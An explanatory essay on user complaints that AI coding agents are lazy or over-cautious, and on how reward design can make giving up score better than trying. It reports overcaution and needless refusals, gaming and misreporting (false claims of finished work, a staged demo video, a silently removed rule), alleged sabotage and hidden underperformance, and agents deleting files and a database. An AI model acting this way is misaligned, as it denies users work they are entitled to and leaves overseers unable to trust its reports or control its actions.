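# Lazy and over-cautious AI agents: what user complaints reveal about rewards for giving up

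## What users complain about and what "cheap abstention" means

Since 2023, users have complained that AI models do less work than they were asked to do, and they usually call this laziness. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described one case to Fortune magazine. A user gave 80 files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude Code reported that all 80 files were done, but the user found that it had opened only 11. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) repeats the story second-hand without naming the user, so it is hard to check, but many users have told similar stories.

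One explanation is that developers score a model's attempts during training, and the scoring may have rewarded giving up more than trying.

### Four kinds of complaint

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a date check to each of the twelve forms in an online shop and then run the shop's tests. The agent can fall short in four ways.

The agent can truncate the work, for example by editing five forms and stopping before the task is done. Rohit Krishnan, one of the users whose complaints Digital Trends collected in late 2023, got shortened answers from GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, where it had earlier given detailed ones. Lynch (2026) recalls in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* that agents in early 2025 often declared a task finished when they had barely begun it. Sometimes the agent postpones the rest. yunjeongiya, a developer who runs 16 Claude Code sessions side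 by side, had an agent suggest mid-task that one part could wait for the next pull request (the next batch of code changes). A short answer alone is little proof of laziness. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an output as lazy only if it is much shorter than the prompt requested and misses at least one explicit requirement, which seems a fair minimum.

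The agent can also edit all twelve forms but leave the date check as an empty function with a comment such as "to do: validate the date". Programmers often use placeholders like this in drafts, but users complain when they get them instead of finished code. Digital Trends reports that Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked ChatGPT to code the game Pong and got placeholders and to-dos, even after Dobos told the model to leave them out.

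In a hand-back, the agent returns the task to the user or asks a needless question about it. In the shop example, the agent explains how to add a date check and leaves the editing to the user, or it edits one form and asks whether to go on to the next. GPT-4 gave Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, an explanation of how to fix some code instead of fixing it. Needless questions appear in an audit of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March 2026 to about ten a day. Which requests count as unnecessary is a matter of judgement, because an agent should ask before deleting a customer database, but users disagree about which other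 actions need permission.

Lastly, the agent can falsely reply that the shop's software does not allow date checks on these forms. A false claim that something is impossible is hard to catch, because a user who knows enough to refute it might not have needed the agent. Users tend to discover it when the same request succeeds in another form. On the forum for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, one user wrote that Google's Gemini refused to write code when prompted in Turkish but started right away on the same prompt in English.

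That comment responded to a stranger refusal, which janswist (2025) reported in *Cursor told me I should learn coding*. janswist had asked Cursor to continue generating code for a racing game. *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* (2025) quotes the reply as "I cannot generate code for you, as that would be completing your work". Cursor said it was unable to do the work, which in effect handed it back to the user. This was true in a way, since the user had apparently pressed the "quick question" button, as someone from Cursor pointed out, and in that mode Cursor's instructions forbid the model to write code.

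### Models, harnesses and effort settings

The Cursor case shows why a product's name is a poor guide to what went wrong inside it. A language model by itself responds to one prompt with text and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and determines when a run ends.

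The harness works in a loop. It sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. If the model outputs a request to open a file, for example, the harness opens the file, adds the contents to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops the loop. Lynch compares the model to a brain and the harness to a body.

When a user complains that an agent quit, the harness may have ended the run. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents in a harness that ended a run after 80 steps or three text-only replies in a row. A user who saw only the last line of such a run could easily mistake the harness's limit for the model's decision.

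Many products also have an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) says that in Claude Code the setting also controls how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets through a long task before checking in with the user. At low effort, Claude is more likely to ask the user for context than to use tokens (the fragments of text that models produce and users pay for) working something out. A question that looks needless may therefore be an intended effect of the setting. If users don't change the setting, it defaults to high for most Claude models and medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's developer documentation.

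The harness only sends the model a label such as "low" or "high", and Anthropic taught the model in training how to respond to that label. So a complaint about the product's low effort setting can also be an indirect complaint about how training defined low effort.

### Rewards and cheap abstention

Developers first train a model to predict text, most of it by human writers. Later they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a second model, or a stand-in for human preferences. OpenAI (2025) describes training codex-1, the model behind its coding agent Codex, this way on real-world coding tasks, partly so that it would run tests repeatedly until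 they passed.

The training program uses only the score and has no separate record of what the user wanted. An attempt that ends in "I don't know" or in handing the task back gets a score like any other. Whether such endings become more common depends on how their scores compare with those of real attempts, including failed ones.

Abstention means ending a task without attempting or finishing it, by declining, saying "I don't know" or handing it back. The term is neutral. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, uses it more narrowly, for an explicit refusal or question where going ahead would produce something wrong, harmful or unjustified. An agent that silently halts halfway gets no credit. Chen and colleagues use evidence to distinguish good stopping from bad. If the source files are read-only and only an administrator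 can unlock them, the agent should report that and stop. A handoff is premature if the agent has not confirmed that it is stuck or has not tried a reasonable remedy, such as rerunning a failed command.

Cheap abstention is a feature of the training payoff: giving up scores better than trying, on tasks the user would want tried. Say a grader awards 1 point for a working fix, deducts 3 for a broken one and gives 0 for a hand-back. A model that gets the shop task right six times in ten earns on average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by trying, and 0 by handing the task back. Training will push it towards the hand-back. (It would have to succeed three times in four to break even; with a deduction of only 1 point the break-even success rate drops to one half, as *TIAR* (2026) works out.)

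A user with a good set of tests would gladly take a fix that works six times in ten and discard the failures. Under this grader, the model raises its score from −0.6 to 0 by handing the task back, and the user gets nothing. This makes cheap abstention an example of what researchers call exploiting a reward, because the model scores well while the user is worse off. But if a broken fix takes the shop offline for a day, the same deduction of 3 may be about right, and the user would want the task handed back too. Whether abstention is cheap depends on how much a broken fix would harm the user as well as on the reward, and whoever set the deduction had to guess at that harm in advance.

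Researchers have produced the effect on purpose. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a payoff of the kind just described, with a bonus for correct answers, a deduction for errors and zero for abstaining. It shows that when answering everything loses points on average, the average reward can climb towards zero while the model drifts into refusing everything, so the training curve would look like steady improvement. In the experiments, the models stopped answering questions that they could demonstrably still solve within ten training steps.

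*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a similar collapse on problems with numerical answers. When wrong answers were penalised so heavily that answering was worthwhile only if the model was right at least nine times in ten, it learned to say "I don't know" on at least 99% of the problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before this training. Answering those problems would almost certainly have earned more reward, so giving up spread well beyond the cases where the reward favoured it. Both experiments asked for a single answer and gave the model an explicit option to abstain, which is quite different from an agent working for hours in a code repository.

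### Admitted and concealed giving up

Complaints such as truncated work and placeholders describe what the user did not get, but agents also differ in whether they admit that work is missing. Suppose an agent is asked to add date checks to twelve forms and edits only five. If it writes "I did five of the twelve", it has given up openly. If it writes "all forms now check dates", it has concealed that it gave up, as Claude Code did with the 80 files.

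Training can treat an admission of giving up as honesty and reward it, often for good reason. OpenAI's *Codex system card*, the safety document for its coding agent, lists false claims of completion among four risks specific to the product. According to *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, a commentary on that document, OpenAI responded by penalising the model for results inconsistent with its actions and rewarding it for acknowledging limitations. This is a sensible defence against lying, but it's impossible to tell from an admission alone whether the model could have done the work. A large enough reward makes "I could not finish this" the safe reply to any task with a fair chance of failure, while too small a reward makes false claims of success relatively more attractive.

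Concealed giving up succeeds only if the grader misses it. A grader that tests all twelve forms will find seven without a date check and fail the attempt regardless of the report, while one that reads only the report will pass it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Even with a careless grader, the reward doesn't favor a false report over honest work if both earn full marks, unless honest work fails more often or the developer also deducts points for long outputs.

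"Lazy" can be an odd word for this behavior. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a convincing video from Codex that showed a feature working before a code change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the result by hand and found that Codex had staged it in an artificial browser environment. Faking the video may well have taken as many steps as an honest test. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, lists similar lapses, including one in which Claude said it was looking after pull requests but wasn't.

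If training is at fault at all, frequent open hand-backs on easy tasks would suggest a grader that rewards admissions of giving up too much, while false reports of success would suggest one that does not check the work. Complaints seldom separate admitted from concealed giving up. Laurenzo's audit counted early quitting and needless permission requests, which the user can see at once, but PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports from the same complaint that Claude also claimed to have completed tasks that it had not.

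### What a complaint leaves open

Developers rarely publish the rewards they use. Users see only the model's reply, and the same disappointing reply could be caused by the reward, the model, the effort setting or the harness. What, then, can a complaint show about the reward?

There are four other explanations besides cheap abstention. The first is product settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a wave of complaints in spring 2026 to a lower default effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning and an instruction to be brief. The second is that models imitate people, whose code and forum posts are full of quick patches and promises to finish later. The third is that users misjudge the models. Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that people who use a model heavily may only think its answers are getting worse. The fourth is the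 opposite of cheap abstention, that agents get too little reward for stopping and that their more serious fault is carrying on when they should have quit. Chen and colleagues blame that fault on training that aims at completion.

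## The complaints from 2023 to 2026

All five explanations concern the same complaints, which have come in waves since late 2023. Most are posts by individual users who showed one bad reply and kept no count of the good ones. In a few cases the evidence is better, because a user kept logs or the developer admitted a fault.

### GPT-4 in late 2023

Complaints that GPT-4 had become lazy spread in November and December 2023. They included reports of the shortened answers, the placeholders in the game of Pong and the code fix that ChatGPT explained but did not make. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reports that users complained about incomplete answers especially when they had asked for code.

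OpenAI responded on 8 December 2023 through the ChatGPT account on X. OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", but wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was not intentional. One user asked how a program could behave differently if nobody had changed it.

Even if the model did not change after 11 November, it may have been lazier than its predecessor from the start, and users may not have noticed until December. OpenAI's follow-up posts, quoted by The Decoder, are consistent with this. OpenAI explained that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in personality and in how often they refuse, and that customers and employees can take a long time to notice a fault that affects only some prompts. OpenAI's statement also covered only the model, not the instructions that ChatGPT sends with each request.

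The replies to OpenAI's post show how loosely people used the word "lazy". One user complained that GPT-4 had become less creative and worse at staying in a role, which has little to do with unfinished work. Another got ChatGPT to write out complete answers by telling it "I don't have fingers". If the trick worked as described, the model was already able to write them. A third asked what people meant by "lazier", and whether their expectations had simply gone up.

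On 25 January 2024 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, the GPT-4 variant most developers were using by then. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) describes it as more thorough at tasks such as writing code, and as a remedy for "cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". This is the best evidence that the 2023 complaints were at least partly justified, since a company has little reason to announce a fix for a problem that does not exist. But OpenAI published no measure of the laziness before or after the update, although the same announcement gives benchmark scores for its new text-search models. OpenAI also did not explain what it had fixed, as The Decoder noted at the time.

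That release was for developers. On 4 February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that GPT-4 in ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy". *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) describes a false impossibility claim from the same period, in which ChatGPT told a user that it could not browse the internet and then did so after the user typed "yes you can". The article also mentions users who asked for a short summary and got an essay, the opposite of truncation, and a developer's guess that the model was slowing down for the winter as people do. It wrongly credits Altman with the December posts from the ChatGPT account, so its second-hand anecdotes deserve some caution.

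All four kinds of complaint appear in this episode, but we don't know how common they were. The Decoder called it unclear whether GPT-4 had got worse, though GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer problems than before on early coding benchmarks. Users had made similar complaints in the summer of 2023, when OpenAI replaced the March version of GPT-4 with a June version.

### Cursor and Codex in 2025

The best-known complaint of 2025 was about Cursor refusing to write more code. In March, janswist reported that after about an hour of coding on a trial subscription, Cursor would not go past 750 to 800 lines of code. It advised janswist to write the game's logic without help, in order to understand the system. janswist was already a senior developer, but had no experience of making games. When janswist kept asking, Cursor gave a similar reply.

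janswist took this for a limit on the length of a file. Another user of the forum had files of more than 1,500 lines and had never seen such a message. When someone from Cursor pointed to the "quick question" mode instead, janswist agreed that this was probably what had happened.

This is a hand-back, and the evidence for it is unusually good, including a screenshot, an explanation from the company and a user who accepted the explanation. It also shows why we shouldn't take a model's reasons at face value. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an instruction not to write code, but the reason it gave was that the user ought to learn. The post reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and had almost 40,000 views, but it is almost worthless as evidence about how developers reward their models.

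OpenAI made a more serious admission that year, acknowledging that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks. In one example that Nolan cites, the task was to change code that did not exist. An admission from the developer is stronger evidence than a stranger's screenshot. But the right response to an impossible task is to stop and explain why, so Codex's fault in that example was failing to give up openly. A user who later finds that nothing has changed may still call the agent lazy.

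### The Laurenzo audit, April 2026

Stella Laurenzo's complaint about Claude Code is the best documented. Laurenzo filed it on 2 April 2026 as an issue on GitHub, where Anthropic collects fault reports about the product. It drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. TechRadar reports that Laurenzo wrote that Claude had been unusable for complex engineering since February, and that every senior engineer on the team had noticed something similar.

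Unlike most people who complain, the team had kept its logs. They covered 6,852 sessions, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (requests to open a file, run a command or the like), according to Claw Times, which drew on The Register.

One measure was how many files Claude read for each edit it made. The average fell from 6.6 in the good period to 2.0 after 8 March. A lower figure isn't a fault by itself, because an agent can make several edits to a file it has just read. But LongPort adds that after 8 March Claude made one edit in three without having read the file, and often put code in the wrong place as a result. That is hard to excuse, though it doesn't quite fit any of the four kinds of complaint, because Claude did the work but skipped the preparation.

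The other measure came from a stop hook, a script that the user writes and the harness runs each time Claude finishes a response. The script can let Claude stop, or it can make Claude continue and tell it why. In an example from claudefa.st, a site with guides to Claude Code, the hook runs the project's tests and blocks Claude from stopping while any of them fail.

Laurenzo's team used a hook that searched for phrases typical of an agent that is trying to get out of work. Each match counted as a violation. There were none before 8 March, and then 173 in 17 days, or about ten a day. Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion* breaks the total down:

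| What the phrase suggested | Matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging ownership of a problem | 73 | "not caused by my changes" |
| Seeking permission | 40 | "should I continue?" |
| Stopping too early | 18 | |
| Two other categories together | 42 | |

The requests for permission are hand-backs, and the early stops are truncation. The largest group is harder to classify. When Claude says that its changes did not cause a bug it found, it may be right, and some users would be annoyed if it repaired code they had not asked it to touch. Counting phrases cannot distinguish these cases from evasion. It also misses most concealed giving up, because an agent that falsely reports success does not need to ask whether to continue.

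The rise from zero to ten a day probably reflects a real change, but the zero is meaningful only if the hook was already running before 8 March or someone searched the older logs for the same phrases. A daily count also goes up when a team runs more sessions, so a count per session would have been more convincing.

According to its text, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the report by analysing its own session logs, and the report ends with Claude's plea to have its ability to think restored. In the Hacker News thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* (2026), a user called noxa claimed authorship of the report and shared the script behind the hook, so a person evidently directed the work. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, pointed out in the thread that a February change had hidden Claude's reasoning from the interface and from the locally stored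 transcripts. Claude could therefore have mistaken reasoning that was missing from the logs for reasoning that never took place. This casts doubt on the report's claims about how deeply Claude was thinking, but not on the file reads or the phrase matches, which do not depend on seeing the reasoning.

Other users in the thread reported similar behaviour. One said Claude had been suggesting that they go to bed, or put a task aside because a deadline was near, and found many of these phrases in the team's script. Another had also seen complaints about "burning too many tokens" in Opus 4.6's output in GitHub's Copilot, which would mean the problem was not limited to Claude Code. But several heavy users had noticed no problems, and one commenter pointed to an independent tracker that showed no decline.

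Both camps may be right. Most of those who saw no problem said they split their work into small, closely specified steps, and one suggested that this was why. Laurenzo's team ran long, complex jobs, where an agent that tends to stop early has more chances to do so than in a five-minute task.

### The rest of the spring and the 80 files

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that by mid-April users were sharing anecdotes and benchmarks on X, GitHub and Reddit, and that many suspected Anthropic had weakened Claude to save computing power, which the company denied. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by the company's replies. In late April, Anthropic conceded that quality had dropped and blamed changes to the product. The complaints had been "grounded in real problems", wrote Willison (2026), a programmer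 who follows these tools closely. This is the only wave in which both sides supplied evidence, through the logs and Anthropic's concession. The concession confirms that Claude Code had got worse, but doesn't confirm every symptom that users reported.

Users made a related complaint about Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released that spring. They said the agent stopped in the middle of long tasks to ask "should we stop here?", or offered a menu with an option to pause and continue later. AI Productivity's *Claude Opus Is Stopping Mid-Task and Asking If It Should Quit* describes the interruptions as coming at random points rather than at natural breaks in the work. These are clear hand-backs, but there are no counts of how often they happened, and users may disagree about which interruptions were random and which were sensible check-ins.

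The case in which Claude Code opened only 11 of 80 files became public in July 2026, when Fortune published Stuart Russell's account. According to Nolan, Claude claimed to have finished and supplied a full report to support the claim. The case therefore involves both truncation, since Claude left 69 files unopened, and concealed giving up.

The story is much weaker evidence than the Laurenzo audit because Fortune received it without the model version, the effort setting or the log. The log matters because "opened" could mean several things. For example, an agent could search all 80 files with one command and then open only the 11 that matched. It would still not have gone through each file, but that is a different failure from inventing results for files it never touched.

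In the summer of 2026, users also complained about agents that did far too much, according to the same article. Matt Shumer, an investor, said that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and a developer named Bruno Lemos said that the model had wiped a production database. OpenAI acknowledged the problem.

Chatbot users also complained. Grush (2026) wrote in *I used to love Claude* that the newer Claude models kept suspecting nefarious purposes behind ordinary questions and misread what the user wanted. This is one journalist's impression over a few weeks. The complaint is also more about the models' suspicion than their lack of effort, although a user who gets no answer may not care about the difference.

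### Complaints about models of late 2026

The complaints continued through August and September. The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026) collects Reddit posts by users who said that the search tool Perplexity had "gotten lazy" and gave shorter answers, and that Claude had turned terse. Short answers alone are weak evidence of laziness. The site is devoted to the drawbacks of AI, so its round-ups don't show how many users were satisfied.

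Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and within a day a user on Hacker News had called it "absolutely horrendous". A more useful complaint in The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) concerns one of Anthropic's Opus models. The model ran a set of tests and searched the output for the word "PASS", which appears if even one test passes, so it missed the tests that had failed. The user is wrongly assured that the work is sound, as when a model hides that it has given up, but this model may only have checked its work badly.

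Other complaints that month were about refusals. In one case from The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026), the free version of Claude declined to draw Sonic the Hedgehog because the character is under copyright. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all complied, so the drawing was feasible. In another, Claude refused to transcribe a handwritten sheet of punk lyrics. It also balked at a book of poetry that had been in the public domain in the United States since January, which one commenter attributed to an outdated copyright filter. All of these are abstentions, but a copyright rule explains them better than a tendency to save effort.

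The latest wave of complaints, in November 2026, went beyond laziness to accusations of sabotage. The background was Anthropic's June release of Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that deliberately made the model less effective at some kinds of AI research without telling users when they were active. Researchers were furious, and Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The hidden safeguards had been in place for two days, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), so a researcher who suspected Claude of secretly doing worse work than it could during that time might have been right.

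Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and this time announced the model's limits. During training, the company had held back skills that could speed up AI development, such as writing faster code for AI chips. According to the launch post quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), the model performs at about the level of the cheaper Opus 5.5 in those areas.

On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a developer who has reportedly done contract work for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine learning research. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that Schirano was so fed up that he built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage", which passes such work to competing models. Schirano also said that Claude would admit to a mistake but never explain it. Breunig argues that a model's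 apology is not evidence of anything, and the Cursor case, where the model gave a reason unrelated to the actual restriction, supports that view.

Other users gave more detail over the next few days. A developer known as Astropulse, who had been sceptical, compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000. KIberblick reports that Astropulse then had Gemini inspect some other projects, and that Gemini found what it called "active decisions" by Claude to slow the tools down. Most complaints don include any test, but the comparison covers only one project and one run with each model, and a difference in skill would produce the same result as sabotage. Gemini could see what Claude's code did, but could not tell from it whether Claude had slowed the tools deliberately.

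Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating service, posted time-stamped records after asking Claude to build filters for race and IQ. By his account, the agent seemed to agree to one of the race rules, then removed it without reporting the change. If the records are complete, this is quite a clear case of concealed giving up. However, many people would find the task objectionable, so the agent may have been avoiding the content rather than the work.

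Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, denied on 27 November that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He wrote that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Users can ask Claude to review and remove those rules. Pearl thought Kozloski's records might show overcaution in practice. By the next day, Anthropic had published no formal statement, and Arbus's posts included no data on how often overcaution occurs.

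Anthropic's own safety documents may contain better data. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, the version of the same model for approved organisations, the model quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tasks. Almost none of the users' complaints give a rate, and this figure covers the kind of work Schirano was complaining about. It is second-hand, though, and its meaning depends on the tasks. Quitting without an experiment is a failure if the task needed one, but it may be the right decision if the answer was already in the materials or the experiment could not have worked.

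## The view that training makes giving up cheaper than trying

A badly chosen reward can teach an agent to give up even if everyone at the company wanted it to work hard. Users who accuse Claude of sabotage assume that somebody intended the bad work, but this explanation doesn't require any such intention.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose that a successful attempt at a task earns 1 point and a failed attempt loses L points. Giving up earns a points, where a may be zero. Trying also takes more work than giving up, and the developer charges c points for the difference, for example by deducting points for long outputs. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, trying earns on average

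p − (1 − p)L − c.

Trying is the better choice when this is more than a, which happens when

p > (a + L + c) / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. If a and c are both zero, it reduces to L/(1 + L), which Che and colleagues call Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. If a broken fix loses 3 points, L is 3 and the break-even rate is three in four, as in the online shop example.

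The simplest grader gives 1 point if the tests pass and nothing otherwise. L, a and c are then all zero, and so is the break-even rate. Any attempt with some chance of success scores higher on average than giving up, so this reward gives a coding agent no reason to quit. This is a problem for the view, which then requires developers to have added something to the grader, such as a penalty for failure or a credit for stopping.

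They had a motive to do so. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that pass-or-fail grading teaches models to guess, since a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". They recommended penalising errors and giving partial or zero credit for abstaining. Che and colleagues write that this advice is spreading among people who evaluate models, and that several research teams have trained models with rewards based on it. According to *TIAR*, one such reward cut hallucinations (confident false answers) by 19.1%. OpenAI similarly rewarded Codex for acknowledging its limitations.

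If L = 1, a = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the break-even rate is (0.3 + 1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.70, so trying earns more reward on average than giving up only if the model would succeed more than 70% of the time. For a user with a good set of tests, a failed attempt wastes a little time, which counts as a loss of 0.2 points, while handing the task back is worth nothing. By the same formula, the user's break-even rate is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.

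On a task with an even chance of success, the model's average reward is −0.1 if it tries and 0.3 if it gives up. For the user, an attempt is worth 0.4 on average and getting the task back is worth nothing. The reward conflicts with the user's interest in this way on every task with a success rate between 0.17 and 0.70, and on this view those tasks produce the complaints. Below 0.17 the user would also prefer that the model give up, and above 0.70 the model tries.

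| Payoff | L | a | c | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Penalty and effort charge | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Penalty and credit for stopping | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.65 |
| All three | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Heavier penalty, with credit and charge | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| The user with good tests | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

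The gap could explain why heavy users of Claude Code disagreed so sharply in the spring of 2026. Splitting work into small steps raises the chance of success on each, perhaps above 0.70, while long jobs like those of Laurenzo's team are more likely to fall in the gap.

If a user counts a failed attempt as a loss of 9 points, the break-even success rate is 0.90, so an agent that tries whenever its chance of success exceeds 0.70 is too bold for that user. The same reward can therefore make an agent lazy for one user and too bold for another.

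### When the grader believes a false excuse

So far, giving up has meant that the agent openly hands the task back and receives a fixed credit. Falsely claiming that the task is impossible is riskier, because the score depends on whether the grader accepts the claim.

Developers have a good reason to include some impossible tasks in training. Codex sometimes claimed to have finished such tasks, and the obvious remedy is to reward a model for reporting that they can't be done. A grader can check a fix by running the tests, but it may have to complete a task itself to disprove a report that the task is impossible, so it will probably reward some false reports.

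Suppose that the grader pays 1 point for a claim of impossibility that it believes, and treats one that it rejects as a failed attempt. If it believes a false claim with probability q, the claim earns q − (1 − q)L on average. Trying beats the claim only when

p > q + c/(1 + L).

With L = 1 and c = 0.1 as before, trying scores higher than making a false claim only if the model's success rate exceeds the rate at which the grader believes such claims by more than 0.05. If the grader believes four in five, a false claim earns an average of 0.6 points, twice the credit for an honest hand-back, and the break-even success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.85.

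If the grader catches more than 35% of false claims that a task is impossible, making such a claim earns less on average than the 0.3 points for openly handing the task back. Even a fairly sloppy check therefore removes the incentive to lie. But the break-even rate only falls back to 0.70, so the user still doesn't get an attempt on most of the disputed tasks.

### Eight answers to one task

The formula compares long-run averages, but training works with a few samples at a time. In group-relative training, the model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer becomes more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. *TIAR* used groups of eight, with rewards of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

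Suppose that a model tries a solvable task eight times. Six answers are wrong, one is "I don't know" and one is right. The rewards add up to −5, so the average is −0.625. Subtracting the average from each reward gives what researchers call the advantage:

| Answer | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 6 | −1 | −0.375 |
| Abstention | 1 | 0 | +0.625 |
| Right | 1 | +1 | +1.625 |

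Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, so it reinforces the abstention, whose advantage is 0.625, even though the model has just solved the same task. GRPO, the most common form of group-relative training, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.70. This raises the abstention's advantage to 0.90 and the correct answer's from 1.625 to 2.33, so training still reinforces the abstention.

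The user with good tests might not mind, because only one attempt in seven succeeded (0.14), slightly below that user's break-even rate of 0.17. But suppose one of the wrong answers had been right. Two attempts in seven would then succeed (0.29), and the user would want the model to try. The group's average reward would be −0.375, so training would still reinforce the abstention, with an advantage of 0.375. If the developer also adds 0.3 for stopping and subtracts 0.1 for effort, the abstention's advantage almost doubles, to 0.725, and each right answer's advantage falls slightly, from 1.375 to 1.325.

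Training still reinforces right answers most strongly, so the model could learn to solve the task before it learns to avoid it. Once right answers outnumber wrong ones, the average reward is above the zero given for abstaining, and training discourages abstention. But abstention may spread first. In a group with six abstentions, one right answer and one wrong one, the average is zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages abstention. If all eight answers are abstentions, the rewards are identical and comparing them gives no signal, and the model has stopped producing the right answers that could have taught it to try again.

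The break-even formula is only a rough guide to the results of such training. Losses on hard questions can also make a model abstain on questions it could answer, which is how Che and colleagues explain the collapse in their experiments. They also found that training can make a model answer too often. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65 whether the developer deducts 1 point or 3. Once abstention is this common, every penalty has the same effect in GRPO as a penalty of 1, and the break-even rate moves to one half. A developer who deducted 3 points, so that the model would answer only when it had at least a three-in-four chance of being right, would get a model that answers more often than intended.

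### Credit for stopping and charges for effort

The formula adds a and c, so raising either by 0.1 makes giving up more attractive by the same amount. But rewarding an agent for stopping should produce different complaints from penalizing it for effort.

A grader can give credit for stopping only if it detects that the model has stopped, so the model has to show this by handing the task back, asking a question or claiming that the task is impossible. The credit matters most on hard tasks, where the model is unlikely to succeed. It gives the model no reason to be careless on tasks it does attempt.

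A penalty for effort applies to long tasks, even easy ones. Every file read and every test slightly lowers the reward, so the penalty should lead to unfinished work, placeholders and skipped checks. If the grader does not look closely, the penalty should also lead agents to hide that they gave up.

Reviewing a file isn't especially hard, so suppose that an honest review of all 80 files that Claude Code said it had finished would satisfy the grader 95% of the time. With L = 1 and no credit for stopping, the penalty for effort would have to exceed 0.9 points before openly handing the task back scored higher, which seems far more than any sensible developer would set. A much smaller penalty can make a false report score higher than honest work if the grader is careless. Suppose that the grader reads only the report and accepts nine in ten false ones. Without a penalty for effort, honest work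 scores 0.9 and a false report 0.8. If the penalty is 0.3 points for reviewing all 80 files and 0.05 for reviewing 11, honest work scores 0.6 and a false report 0.75.

Laurenzo's audit contains complaints of both types. Claude read fewer files per edit, which would fit a penalty for effort, and asked for permission more often, which would fit a reward for stopping. But a penalty for effort can also lead an agent to hand work back, because asking the user a question takes fewer tokens than investigating. Claude Code's effort setting affects both file reading and check-ins, so one change to that setting could have had both effects without any new reward.

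An agent can also give up partway through a task. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that may stop at any point while it writes out its reasoning. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward between the two. If the model already attempts problems as well as it can, the best rule is to stop as soon as the expected value of continuing falls below the reward for stopping. This rule applies the break-even formula, with L and c set to zero, at every step.

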